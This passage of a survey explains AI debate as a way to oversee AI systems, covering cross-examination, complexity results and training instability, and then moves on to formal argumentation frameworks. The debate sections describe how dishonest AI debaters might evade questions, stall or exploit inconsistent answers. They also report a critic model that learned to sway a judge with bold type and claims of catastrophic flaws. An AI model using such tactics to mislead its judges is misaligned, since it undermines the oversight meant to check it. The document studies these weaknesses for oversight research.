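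In the iceberg debate, Bob asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. The copy doesn't know whether he will go on to dispute that the displacement increases or that the water spills over, so it can't pick the reading that suits the dispute. Bob's next move depends on the answer:

- If the copy says "only ice", he disputes the step from a larger displacement to spilled water.
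- If it says "ice and air", he disputes the claim that the displacement increases.
- If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

Alice gains nothing by having her copies choose at random. If they pick each reading half the time, ten questions will produce both answers more than 99% of the time. In the primes example, the copy says that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10. This makes Alice's second subclaim false, because 7 is the only prime in that range.

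The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it uses little of the judge's time. This new kind of move makes up for the lack of space in the debate. Cross-examination has much the same effect as making the liar name a digit at the start of the pixel game, but it also settles details that nobody thought to write down. Barnes and colleagues add that debaters can use it to build a set of claims they both accept, or to make an opponent take a position on a question the opponent has been avoiding.

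Cross-examination settles what Alice means, but the judge still has to understand why the answer matters. If the copy says "only ice", the judge must see that a larger volume of ice below the surface doesn't have to raise the water level.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also solves the problem of states that are too large to describe. Bob asks copies of Alice saved at the start of the debate for single details, such as bit 512 of the state at step 1,000,000. Each copy answers one question without knowing the other questions. If the copies usually give the same answer to the same question, their answers amount to a complete record of the calculation, even though it is too long to write down.

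Since the record ends in a false result, at least one of its steps must be wrong. Bob can now use the halving method to narrow the dispute to that step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If Alice states those bits as they are in the record, the judge sees the mistake. If she changes one, Bob asks several copies the same question and shows that their answers contradict hers.

With cross-examination, the result also depends on how the copies would answer every possible question. The list of those answers can be exponentially long, so the search through possible debates that keeps ordinary debate within PSPACE no longer works. Perfect debaters can then settle any question in NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), the class of questions for which a correct "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that can be checked in exponential time.

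Suppose a network has $2^{100}$ points, and a short rule determines which points are linked. Alice claims that each point can be coloured red, green or blue so that no two linked points have the same colour, but a full list of colours would be far too long to write down.

If she is right, her copies can answer every question from one valid colouring, and Bob will find no contradiction. If she is wrong, any fixed set of answers gives the same colour to at least one linked pair. Bob finds such a pair and asks one copy about the first point and another copy about the second. Neither copy knows which point the other was asked about, so they can't coordinate their answers to avoid a clash.

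Cross-examination resembles the way police question two suspects in separate rooms. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that an efficient judge can check the answer to any NEXP question by questioning two provers who can't communicate, even if the provers are on the same side. Like Shamir's proof for a single prover, theirs doesn't hold if the calculation depends on human judgement as a black box. Cross-examination still works in that case, but it needs debaters who oppose each other and play perfectly.

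No real AI system could search $2^{100}$ points for a clash, so we can learn little from the result about what cross-examination can do for debaters with limited computing power. It also doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. The idea that short answers can hold a debater to an argument too long to write out does carry over to practical debates.

"Cross-examination" has a second meaning in the theory of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it for games like their circuit debate, which don't involve questions to earlier copies.

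### Evasive answers and obscure questions

Alice's copy can avoid committing to an answer by saying that a question is badly framed or that neither option is right. Barnes and colleagues hope that Bob can then rephrase the question and, if the copy keeps refusing, show the judge that it is being evasive. Alice also shouldn't be able to rely on a claim later if her copy refused to endorse it. Barnes and colleagues call their general argument "hand-wavy" and accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

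Some questions are badly framed, and an honest debater has to be able to say so. The judge may then have to decide whether a complaint is sincere, as in the free-text debates. Alice is still worse off than in those debates, because her copy doesn't know which answer would help her.

Obscure questions cause trouble for the honest side. One commenter suggested a simpler rule, under which a debater and an earlier copy of itself both answer a yes-or-no question, and the debater loses at once if the answers differ. The commenter noted that Bob could abuse this rule by asking something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest copies might well disagree, such as a harder version of the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound.

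A second commenter noticed that the debater and the copy could avoid contradicting each other by always answering "yes". To prevent this, the system could randomly reverse the question for one of them, for example by asking whether an animal is not a dog instead of whether it is a dog. Questions with free-form answers avoid this problem, but then someone has to decide whether "dog" and "canine" count as different answers.

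The original rules have a related weakness, because they let debaters show the judge whichever of about ten answers they like best. Suppose that an honest copy gives a careless or muddled answer 5% of the time. The chance of at least one such answer in ten is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

A dishonest debater could therefore make an honest opponent look inconsistent in two out of five attempts. Showing the judge all ten answers would help, since one odd answer out of ten looks very different from an even split.

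The human debates could not test these problems properly, because a person cannot be copied. Instead, the researchers used "good-faith backtracking". If a debater's answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the statement in question, agreed on the answer and replayed the debate from there. This works only if the debaters cooperate, since someone who is losing could keep asking to go back.

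Barnes and colleagues also designed, but had not tested, a version for two teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room so that they can later answer a question without knowing how the debate went. The opposing team sees this answer alongside one from the partner who stayed, and wins outright if its own absent member correctly guesses which is which. Commenters pointed out that a team expecting to lose should make this challenge immediately, because a random guess wins half the time.

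### Whether AI systems could learn to play this way

The theory assumes that Bob knows how copies of Alice would answer, because both debaters are copies of the same model. In a small case like the iceberg, he can ask them. When there are too many possible questions, he has to know which one will reveal the flaw. Being a copy of the same model doesn't guarantee that he knows this, since each debater may put all its effort into its own side of the argument.

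Barnes told Filan that the debaters would be copies of the same model and would share activations, the intermediate results of the model's calculations. This could let Bob see what Alice is planning to say. But it requires a special design, and developers couldn't get the same effect by having two separate chatbots debate each other.

Training could also be unstable. A dishonest debater does better when its copies agree with each other and the opponent can't predict their answers. These goals conflict if the opponent is also a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and teammates lose if they choose different moves. A team that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, but teammates who choose at random often fail to match. Barnes and colleagues think the formal version of cross-examination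 has no equilibrium, so training might never converge.

Honest debaters have an advantage here because all their copies can answer from the facts and so agree without coordinating. But this advantage only helps once training has found honest play. The judge in these debates assumes that one debater is completely honest. This makes honesty the best strategy if the judge then favours it over every dishonest strategy, but it may not reward a model for becoming slightly less dishonest. One commenter was more hopeful because a debater who lies more often will usually be caught first, but warned that this depends on how much judges care about lies that don't affect the main question.

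Barnes and colleagues were also unsure what the judge should conclude when a debater concedes an objection. They told judges to assume that a conceded objection was probably valid, but they were fairly sure this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to raise any objection more likely than that to succeed. The honest debater, who is already likely to win, may concede a weak objection rather than risk the whole debate on it.

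There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of cross-examination in debates between language models. This is surprising because a language model is much easier to copy than a person. A developer only has to rerun the model on the transcript up to the relevant statement. In the simpler debates of Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to use bold type and capital letters and to insist that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. If a judge model is this easy to sway, it might also overreact to trivial differences between two copies' answers, so anyone testing cross-examination would need to count how often honest debaters lose for this reason.

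A trial would also need questions with a clear meaning. Cross-examination can settle what a debater meant by a word, but not what the person who asked the question meant. The OpenAI researchers dropped several promising physics problems after finding a reasonable case for a different answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) instead prompts each debater to look for a plausible interpretation of the question that makes their assigned answer right. Two debaters who follow this instruction could stay consistent throughout cross-examination and still be arguing about different questions.

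## Attacks in formal argumentation and in AI debate

A debater who has found a flaw and established what the opponent means must still be able to raise the right kind of objection. Designers of AI debate have decided which objections to allow separately for each protocol. Philosophers and computer scientists who study formal argumentation have a more general vocabulary for the ways one argument can attack another and the moves people make in a dispute.

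### Argumentation frameworks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. He called this pair an *argumentation framework*. Suppose a team is deciding whether to accept a change to a program, and four arguments come up:

- *Fix*: The team should accept the change, because it stops a crash.
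- *Bug*: The team should reject the change, because it makes a function return the wrong value for an empty list.
- *Manual*: The function returns the right value, because the manual for the library it uses says that the library handles empty lists.
- *Version*: The manual doesn't apply, because it describes version 3 of the library and the team uses version 2.

*Bug* attacks *Fix*, *Manual* attacks *Bug*, and *Version* attacks *Manual*. *Fix* doesn't attack *Bug*, because the team agrees that a wrong value would be worse than the crash. These definitions determine which arguments the team can accept together:

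- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks itself or another member.
- A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- To find the *grounded extension*, start with the arguments that have no attackers, add every argument they defend, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.
- A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

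Write $F(S)$ for all the arguments that a set $S$ defends. The calculation is then

$$F(\emptyset) = \{\textit{Version}\}, \qquad F(\{\textit{Version}\}) = \{\textit{Version}, \textit{Bug}\}.$$

*Version* has no attackers, and it defends *Bug* by attacking *Manual*. Nothing defends *Fix* against *Bug*, so the calculation stops. The grounded extension is {*Version*, *Bug*}, which is also the only stable extension, and the team rejects the change.

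Suppose the programmer adds to *Manual* that the team already uses version 3. *Manual* and *Version* then attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The two stable extensions, {*Version*, *Bug*} and {*Manual*, *Fix*}, lead to opposite decisions. The grounded extension suits a cautious judge who accepts only what the arguments settle, while each stable extension is a complete position that someone could defend. Some frameworks have no stable extension, for example when each of three witnesses says that the next one is lying.

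The grounded extension can also be described as a game, as in *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019), a paper on checking debates by computer. A proponent puts forward an argument, then the opponent and the proponent take turns attacking the argument just made. The first argument belongs to the grounded extension if the proponent can always reach a point where the opponent has no reply. In the original example, a proponent of *Bug* answers *Manual* with *Version* and wins. If *Manual* and *Version* attack each other, the two sides can keep repeating them forever, so the proponent cannot force a win.

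This game is much like AI debate, in which a single exchange follows one path through a large tree of possible replies. But an AI debate is supposed to end at a claim the judge can check, whereas here whoever makes the last unanswered argument wins. Dung sums up this principle with the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". If the reviewer made up the version number and the programmer doesn't know the real one, *Version* still has no attacker, so the reviewer wins.

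### What the diagram leaves out

Dung deliberately ignores what arguments are made of and considers only which arguments attack which others. The holiday debate therefore has the same framework as the debate about the code. Bob's point that Bali is warmer attacks the argument for Alaska, the point about the late passport attacks Bob's point, and the point about the expedited passport service attacks the one about the late passport. In both debates, the second and fourth arguments survive.

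Someone also has to decide which arguments attack which. Suppose the team does use version 2, but both versions handle empty lists in the same way. The version number in *Version* is then correct, but its conclusion that the manual doesn't apply is wrong. The programmer can answer only by attacking *Version* as a whole. If *Version* also attacks an argument that all the team's libraries are up to date, the programmer's answer removes that attack too, even though it was a good one.

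Attacks make up a small share of the relations between claims in debates. *Arguing with Doubt* (Müller, 2024) cites an analysis of six collections of debates, which found that 62% of these relations were inferences, where one claim supports another, 23% were rephrasings, and 15% were conflicts. Many of the inferences link premises to conclusions within a single argument, and an argumentation framework does not show them.

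### Premises, conclusions and inferences

ASPIC+ is a method for building arguments and working out the attacks between them. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) is a tutorial on it. The user supplies premises and rules of inference. Some premises are axioms, which nobody can dispute, and the others are open to attack. *Strict* rules guarantee their conclusions, as in a mathematical proof, while *defeasible* rules only make their conclusions reasonable to believe until someone gives a reason not to.

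Suppose an AI coding agent argues that its change is safe because all the tests pass. Write $p$ for "all the tests pass", $q$ for "the change is safe", and $d_1$ for the defeasible rule $p \Rightarrow q$. A reviewer can attack this argument in three ways:

| Attack | What the reviewer argues for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining a premise | $\neg p$ | The test log shows two failures. |
| Rebutting a conclusion | $\neg q$ | On this input, the new version deletes a customer's files. |
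| Undercutting an inference | $\neg d_1$ | The tests never run the code that changed. |

The undercutting argument shows only that the passing tests are no reason to think the change is safe, and leaves open whether it is. The reviewer can state this argument because ASPIC+ lets the user name each defeasible rule, and the name works as a sentence meaning "this rule applies here". The user may leave a rule unnamed, but then nobody can undercut it. That would be a failure of representational expressiveness, since the language would have no sentence for the objection.

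Modgil and Prakken don't allow anyone to rebut the conclusion of a strict rule or undercut the rule itself. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one premise must be false, so the attacker must target something earlier in the argument. This is awkward for a reviewer who has good evidence against the conclusion but can't tell which of ten premises is false. The reviewer can argue that since the conclusion is false and nine premises are true, the tenth must be false, but the same reasoning works against every premise. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has much the same problem.

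When two arguments conflict, the judge may also have to decide which is stronger. In ASPIC+, an undercutting attack always succeeds, but a rebutting or undermining attack fails if its target is stronger. Modgil and Prakken show how hard this can be with the example of a professor who snores in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, and the library can deny access to people who misbehave, but it can't deny access to professors. The rule that snoring is misbehaviour is the weakest of the three, and the rule about denying access for misbehaviour is the strongest.

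The library can keep the professor out if only the last rule in each argument counts, but not if an argument is as weak as its weakest part. Some researchers prefer the first method for legal rules, because the real conflict is between the two rules about access. But Modgil and Prakken give an argument of the same form about whether a fitness lover born in Scotland likes whisky. The second method seems better there, because any doubt about whether the person is Scottish should carry over to the conclusion. A judge therefore needs to know what the arguments are about, even when their structure and the ranking of the rules are fully specified.

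### The moves in a dispute

The methods described so far calculate what follows from a given body of information. *Argumentation Without Arguments* (2010) calls the proponent and opponent in such calculations "just metaphors". Dialogue systems, by contrast, set rules for real participants, who may know different things and choose what to say.

Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, reviews many such systems. Besides separating the topic language from the communication language, these systems keep a public record of each speaker's commitments. These need not match the speaker's beliefs, since a guilty defendant can maintain their innocence throughout a trial. The most common moves are:

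| Move | Effect on the speaker's commitments | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim $\varphi$ | Adds $\varphi$ | Ask why, claim the opposite, or concede |
| Ask why $\varphi$ | None | Argue for $\varphi$ or retract it |
| Argue that $\varphi$ holds since $S$ | Adds the premises $S$ | Challenge or concede each premise; in some systems, give a counterargument |
| Concede $\varphi$ | Adds $\varphi$ | None |
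| Retract $\varphi$ | Removes $\varphi$ | None |
| Ask whether $\varphi$ | None | Claim $\varphi$, claim the opposite, or decline to commit |

Prakken compares the "expressiveness and strictness" of these systems by trying to fit the same short dispute into each. Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga concedes the airbag but says that the car isn't safe, because newspapers have reported airbags going off for no reason. Paul concedes that newspapers have reported this but answers that they are unreliable about technology, which undercuts her argument. Olga then points out that the car has a very high top speed, and Paul retracts his claim.

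Some dialogue systems have trouble representing this ordinary conversation. In a 1979 system by Jim Mackenzie, speakers get one move per turn, so Paul can't concede one point and dispute another in the same turn. He also has to turn his undercutting argument into the denial of a premise Olga never stated. A 1995 system by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe makes each speaker concede or challenge every premise, including unstated ones, so Olga must do one or the other with the premise that having an airbag makes the car safe. If she concedes it, she also has to concede Paul's original claim. If she challenges it, Paul has to defend a premise neither of them wanted to discuss.

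Strict rules can even keep a decisive argument out of the debate. The following example applies an abstract one from Prakken to code. Alice has an input on which a program fails, while Bob only weakly believes that the program has no bugs. Alice claims that there is a bug, and Bob replies that there isn't. The rules now require Alice to ask him why. Bob can only repeat that there is no bug, and the dialogue ends because neither of them may repeat a move. Alice never gets to show the failing input, because Bob never had to ask her for it. The language can describe the input, so this is a failure of move expressiveness.

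Prakken's own system gives the speakers more freedom. Every reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. A move stands if the other side has surrendered to it or if none of the attacks on it stands. The proponent is winning whenever the opening claim stands. In one version, an attack is allowed only if it would make the speaker the current winner, which rules out irrelevant remarks such as Alice's weather reports in the feature debate about travel documents.

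A debater can still hold off defeat by asking "why?" about every new premise. Prakken mentions two remedies. The system can start from a set of facts that nobody may dispute, or a third party can reverse the burden of proof, so that whoever asked "why?" has to give an argument against the premise.

The rules can also produce a verdict that doesn't match the arguments. In one simple game, the opening claim can follow from everything said so far even though its proponent has no winning move left. Prakken proved that this doesn't happen in certain games that allow every relevant move, so restricting moves to keep a debate focused can make the verdict less accurate.

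### Which moves AI debate allows

The table compares five forms of AI debate with this inventory. Their designers did not use these categories, so the entries are an interpretation of the rules. "Recursive debate" is the format that Barnes and colleagues used with human debaters, where each round is about an objection from the previous one. The next column adds cross-examination to that format. In the last column, the debater is Bob, the estimator.

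| Can a debater... | Feature debate | Free-text debate | Recursive debate | With cross-examination | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dispute a premise? | Not needed, as all stated facts are true | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a low probability |
| argue for the opposite conclusion? | Yes, with other facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, can only give the claim a low probability |
| dispute an inference? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if Alice lists it as a subclaim |
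| dispute the framing? | No | Yes | Partly, with a rival argument | Partly, with a rival argument | No |
| dispute a term? | No | Yes | Yes, if there is room | Yes, by asking an earlier copy | No |
| doubt a claim without a counterargument? | No | Yes, but the opponent can ignore it | Only by making it an objection and defending it | Yes, with a question | Yes |
| concede a point? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by raising a probability |

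Free-text debate has the most complete column because a debater can make every move in the inventory in English. But it was also the format in which dishonest debaters found it easy to dodge and stall. Nothing obliges the opponent to reply, and only the judge keeps track of commitments. The stricter formats allow fewer moves but attach consequences to them.

In feature debate, a fact can have the same effect as an undercutting argument, which attacks an inference, if the judge already knows how the facts are related. For example, reporting that a security hole has a fix cancels the effect of reporting the hole. The debaters can't explain such a connection to a judge who doesn't know about it. In prover-estimator debate, the rules determine what the subclaims imply, so Bob can doubt the subclaims but not the way they combine. Alice can let him doubt the inference by listing "if these are true,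 the conclusion follows" as another subclaim.

None of the three attacks in ASPIC+ fits a misleading framing of a problem. Each targets a particular premise, conclusion or inference, but a dishonest debater may have chosen a breakdown of the problem in which every claim is true. An honest debater can offer a better breakdown, so it helps that both sides in the recursive format write an argument at the same time. Kovařík and Carey suggest a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they warn that it may be harder to judge than the original question.

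Formal systems mostly avoid disputes about words, because their users fix the meaning of each symbol in advance. A lawyer's cross-examination still fits badly into Prakken's system, because the early questions neither attack the testimony nor surrender to it. In his example, a witness says that a suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether that day fell in the summer holiday, and finally whether students aren't all away in the summer. The early questions work because the witness can't see where they lead. In AI debate, cross-examination avoids the problem because the debater asks the questions outside the main exchange and brings back only the useful answer, as evidence for an ordinary objection.

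**Doubt.** Bob may have no evidence against a claim and still see no reason to believe it. Müller points out that most versions of Dung's model don't allow for such doubt, because a judge has to accept every argument that nobody attacks. His thesis proposes rules that let people reject an unattacked argument just because they doubt it.

Theorists of argument outside formal logic have long allowed people to doubt an argument, but whether the doubter needs evidence depends on which part they doubt. Suppose Alice says that a library is safe because a security expert said so. Müller explains that Bob can question a premise, such as whether the expert really said this, without giving a reason, and Alice must answer. If he questions the inference by asking whether the expert is trustworthy, he needs some evidence that the expert isn't.

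Debate protocols have to make doubting a claim risky, or a losing debater will doubt everything. In the theoretical version of recursive debate, Bob can doubt a subclaim just by selecting it, but he can follow only one path and loses if he picks a sound subclaim.

In prover-estimator debate, a low probability from Bob, the estimator, works like the question "why?". He loses reward if he exaggerates his doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare his job to code review, where reviewers have a hard time spotting a bug but can often estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests.

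In Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game, a 1994 model of the stage before a civil trial, a party can challenge the other side's challenge, and the disputed claim then goes to the court. In AI debate, the claim would go to the judge. This would stop an endless series of "whys", but only if the judge can assess the claim without further argument.

### The dispute over relevance

Kovařík and Carey say that Prakken's review describes a language "particularly suitable" for their purposes, but that the large literature on Dung's frameworks seems less relevant for two reasons. It focuses on non-monotonic reasoning, in which claims can be retracted. It also takes the debate language and the structure of the arguments as given, whereas they want to study how arguments relate to an underlying model of the world.

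The first reason is weak. Reasoning is non-monotonic if new information can overturn a conclusion. In the code example, the grounded extension supports accepting the change until someone adds *Version*, and then it supports rejecting it. New information can also change the minds of judges in AI debate. In Kovařík and Carey's own model, this happens to the judge of the lamp with three switches.

Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* separates systems for drawing conclusions from systems for conducting a dialogue, and the rules on whether speakers may retract claims belong to the second kind. A designer who wants debaters to stand by their claims can therefore omit or penalise the "retract" move and still use a grounded extension to decide which arguments survive. Several of the dialogue systems in the review that Kovařík and Carey praise use grounded extensions.

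Their second reason is a fair criticism of the 1995 model. Modgil and Prakken make much the same criticism, noting that the model is too abstract to guide anyone in deriving arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge, and they present ASPIC+ as a way to fill this gap. In ASPIC+, the premises and rules determine which arguments exist and where each can be attacked, so a designer no longer has to take the arguments as given and can see which objections disappear if, say, a rule has no name.

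This answers the complaint about structure but only part of the complaint about the world, because the premises in ASPIC+ are sentences that someone supplies and may be false. Modgil and Prakken look for conditions under which the accepted conclusions are consistent, whereas Kovařík and Carey measure how far the outcome of a debate is from the truth.

The two approaches could be combined by letting the framework depend on the state of the world. Suppose the function works with version 3 of the library but not with version 2, and the judge can look up which one the team uses. The verdict is then right in both cases. If the team uses version 2, the check defeats *Manual*, and the grounded extension is {*Version*, *Bug*}. If the team uses version 3, the check defeats *Version*, and the grounded extension is {*Manual*, *Fix*}.

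Without the check, the debaters can make the same four arguments in both worlds, with *Manual* and *Version* attacking each other. The grounded extension is then empty in both, so the judge can't use it to decide whether to accept the change. Ben-Porath and Lipman's measurability requirement also fails here, because the same messages are available in both worlds.

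## How the expressive power of argumentation formalisms is measured

When *Manual* and *Version* attack each other, the framework for the code debate has two stable extensions, one for accepting the change and one for rejecting it. Researchers in formal argumentation measure a formalism's expressive power by which collections of positions its frameworks can produce. A collection of sets is *realizable* in a formalism, under a given acceptance rule, if some framework of that formalism has exactly those sets as its extensions.

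Complexity classes separate strong debate formats from weak ones, but they are too coarse for comparing argumentation formalisms. In *On the Relative Expressiveness of Argumentation Frameworks, Normal Logic Programs*, Strass (2014) points out that deciding whether a Dung framework has a stable extension is NP-complete, as is the corresponding problem for propositional logic and all but one of the other languages he studies. He therefore counts one language as at least as expressive as another if it can encode every set of two-valued interpretations that the other can.

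### Three claims that can't all be true

Suppose a debate turns on these claims:

- $m$: The meeting was on Monday.
- $d$: Carol wrote the report the day after the meeting.
- $r$: Carol wrote the report on Monday.

Any two of them can be true together. If $m$ and $d$ are true, Carol wrote the report on Tuesday. If $m$ and $r$ are true, she wrote it on the day of the meeting, and if $d$ and $r$ are true, the meeting was on Sunday. But the three can't all be true, so a good framework for this dispute would have the stable extensions $\{m,d\}$, $\{m,r\}$ and $\{d,r\}$.

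No Dung framework has exactly these stable extensions. Suppose one did. A stable extension attacks every argument outside it, so $m$ or $d$ attacks $r$. But $r$ belongs to an extension with $m$ and to one with $d$, and extensions are conflict-free, so neither $m$ nor $d$ attacks $r$, which is a contradiction.

A program that recorded the debate as a Dung framework would therefore have to distort it. If it entered no attacks, it would accept all three claims. If it made $m$ and $d$ attack each other, the stable extensions would be $\{m,r\}$ and $\{d,r\}$. Because $r$ is in both, it would count as settled, although nobody has given evidence for it.

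The proof still works if the framework contains extra arguments that belong to no extension. Baumann (2020), in *On the Existence of Characterization Logics and Fundamental Properties of Argumentation Semantics*, presents an exact test, which Dunne and colleagues discovered. A collection built from finitely many arguments is realizable with stable extensions if and only if it meets two conditions:

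- No set in the collection contains another.
- If a set leaves out an argument that appears elsewhere in the collection, the set has a member that never appears together with that argument.

The three pairs meet the first condition but not the second, because $\{m,d\}$ leaves out $r$, which appears with $m$ in one of the other pairs and with $d$ in the other.

Some collections fail this test but are realizable under another acceptance rule. *Preferred extensions* are the largest conflict-free sets that defend all their members, and they don't have to attack every argument outside the set. Baumann gives the example of $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,d,e\}$ and $\{b,c,e\}$, which can be the preferred extensions of a Dung framework but not its stable ones. The example with the three claims is still not realizable as preferred extensions, because any two sets in a realizable collection must between them contain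 a pair of arguments that never appear together, and in that example every pair appears together in some set.

Joint attacks do solve the problem. In a *SETAF*, a kind of framework that Nielsen and Parsons introduced in 2006, several arguments can attack another one together even if none of them attacks it alone. Linsbichler, Pührer and Strass (2016), in *Characterizing Realizability in Abstract Argumentation*, realize the three pairs with these attacks:

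$$\{m,d\} \to r, \qquad \{m,r\} \to d, \qquad \{d,r\} \to m.$$

A joint attack takes effect only when all the attackers are present. The set $\{m,d\}$ attacks $r$, and the other two attacks don't affect it because both need $r$. The set $\{m,d,r\}$ attacks its own members, so it isn't conflict-free, and a single claim attacks nothing, so it isn't a stable extension. The stable extensions are therefore the three pairs. Strass gives a general construction, using only joint attacks, for any non-empty collection in which no set contains another.

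### Support and acceptance conditions

Arguments can also support each other, which neither Dung frameworks nor SETAFs represent directly. In 2010, Brewka and Woltran introduced *abstract dialectical frameworks*, or ADFs, which can represent both attack and support. Each statement in an ADF has an *acceptance condition*, a rule that determines whether it is accepted, based on which other statements are accepted. A *model* of the ADF is a set of accepted statements that contains exactly those whose conditions hold.

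Dung frameworks and SETAFs are special cases of ADFs. In a Dung framework, the condition for every argument is that none of its attackers is in the set. In the SETAF for the three claims, the condition for $r$ is "not $m$ or not $d$". An ADF could also make $r$ acceptable only if a witness statement $w$ is in the set.

A link from one statement to another is *attacking* if accepting the first never changes the second from unacceptable to acceptable. It is *supporting* if accepting the first never changes the second from acceptable to unacceptable. An abstract dialectical framework (ADF) is *bipolar* if each of its links is attacking or supporting. Most links in ordinary arguments seem to be attacking or supporting, but a statement's effect on another can also depend on which other statements are accepted.

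The lamp with three switches is an example. It is off when none or two of the switches are up. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ mean that the first, second and third switch is up, the collection of positions in which the lamp is off is

$$\emptyset, \quad \{x,y\}, \quad \{x,z\}, \quad \{y,z\}.$$

A general ADF can state this directly by making each statement acceptable if exactly one of the other two is in the set. The link from $y$ to $x$ is neither attacking nor supporting, because adding $y$ makes $x$ acceptable when $z$ is absent and unacceptable when $z$ is present.

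This doesn't prove that bipolar ADFs can't realize the collection, because other acceptance conditions produce the same four models. Strass calculated that 2,401 ADFs produce these models, and used a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to check that none is bipolar. There is also a fairly short proof by hand, although Strass thought one would need a laborious list of cases.

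The ADF has to exclude the sets $\{x\}$, $\{y\}$, $\{z\}$ and $\{x,y,z\}$. To exclude a set, at least one acceptance condition must fail for a member of the set or hold for a statement outside it. Suppose the condition for $x$ fails at $\{x\}$. It must hold at $\{x,y\}$ and $\{x,z\}$, so $y$ and $z$ both support $x$. The condition then can't hold at $\{y\}$ or $\{z\}$, because it must fail at $\{y,z\}$ and adding a supporter can't make it fail. It must also hold at $\{x,y,z\}$, because it holds at $\{x,y\}$. The condition for $x$ therefore excludes only one of the four unwanted sets, and the result is the same if it starts by excluding a different one. The other two conditions can also exclude only one set each, so at least one unwanted set remains.

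### The hierarchy and its price

The table lists the four formalisms from least to most expressive. Each can realize every collection that the one above it can, and the last column gives an example of a collection that the one above cannot realize.

| Formalism | A statement is acceptable if | Newly realizable collection |
|---|---|---|
| Dung framework | none of its attackers is in the set | |
| SETAF | no group of joint attackers is entirely in the set | $\{m,d\}, \{m,r\}, \{d,r\}$ |
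| Bipolar ADF | its condition holds, and each link attacks or supports | $\emptyset, \{a\}$ |
| General ADF | its condition holds | $\emptyset, \{x,y\}, \{x,z\}, \{y,z\}$ |

Strass proved that this order holds without SETAFs, and Linsbichler and colleagues proved that it also holds with them, under four acceptance rules. They also wrote a program that, given a collection, either builds a suitable framework or reports that none exists.

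The bipolar example has a single statement $a$ that supports itself. Its condition holds exactly when $a$ is in the set, so both $\emptyset$ and $\{a\}$ are models. This is a doubtful kind of expressive power, because it lets a claim serve as its own evidence. Strass also studies the stricter *stable model* rule, which doesn't allow circular support. Under this rule, general ADFs can no longer realize more than bipolar ones, and no ADF can realize the lamp collection, because one stable model can't contain another.

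Under the more permissive rule, general ADFs can realize any collection, as propositional logic can. Strass's construction goes through every set of statements, making the conditions hold for the set's members and fail for all other statements if the set is in the collection, and doing the opposite if it isn't. With 20 statements, the construction specifies each condition for about a million sets. A condition may have a much shorter form, as with the lamp, but realizability doesn't require one. Strass names succinctness, the size of the smallest framework that realizes a collection, as the natural next question.

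Many questions about general ADFs are also harder to decide, by one level of the polynomial hierarchy, the series of classes that starts with P and NP. Deciding whether a bipolar ADF has a stable model is NP-complete, as it is for a Dung framework, but for a general ADF it is complete for $\Sigma_2$P, the class of problems that debates with two messages can decide.

When 20 statements linked to $x$ are undecided, a program may have to check about a million combinations of them to establish that $x$ will be acceptable whatever happens. If the ADF is bipolar and the program is told which links are attacking, it only has to check the worst case, in which all the undecided attackers are in the set and all the undecided supporters are out. Bipolar ADFs can therefore express more than Dung frameworks without needing much more computation.

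### When some of the arguments are uncertain

Debaters often don't know which premises an opponent accepts or which inferences the opponent will make. An *incomplete framework* represents this uncertainty by marking some arguments as certain and others as possibly absent. Each way of resolving it gives an ordinary Dung framework, called a *completion*.

*Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, 2026) measures expressive power by the sets of completions a formalism can generate. This measure compares diagrams of arguments and attacks, so it doesn't depend on an acceptance rule. The paper applies it to ASPIC+, which builds arguments from premises and rules.

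Suppose Bob accepts that all the tests pass. Alice doesn't know whether he also accepts the rule "if the tests pass, the code works", but she knows that he accepts "if the code works, the release is safe". One of the two completions contains only the premise about the tests, and the other also contains the argument that the code works and the longer argument that the release is safe.

A plain incomplete framework can't generate just these two. Both of the extra arguments would have to be uncertain, so the framework would also have a completion with one but not the other. Ruling this out requires *dependencies*, which are rules about which uncertain arguments can appear in a completion together. The framework needs two here, one requiring the longer argument whenever the shorter one is present, and one requiring the reverse.

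Incomplete frameworks with dependencies can also express that two uncertain arguments never appear together, which ASPIC+ with uncertain rules or premises can't. Suppose Bob might argue from the premise that the library is version 2 or from the premise that it is version 3, but certainly not from both. A dependency can rule out every completion that contains both arguments. In ASPIC+, one completion always includes every uncertain premise or rule, so it contains both arguments.

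Proietti and Yuste-Ginel also prove that uncertain rules are strictly more expressive than uncertain premises. Suppose Alice doesn't know whether Bob accepts that the tests pass. If he does, he may or may not infer that the code works, and separately may or may not infer that the team can release it today. Three uncertain rules, one of which introduces the claim about the tests, give five completions with at most three arguments in them:

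- no arguments;
- only the claim about the tests;
- that claim and the argument that the code works;
- that claim and the argument that the team can release today;
- all three.

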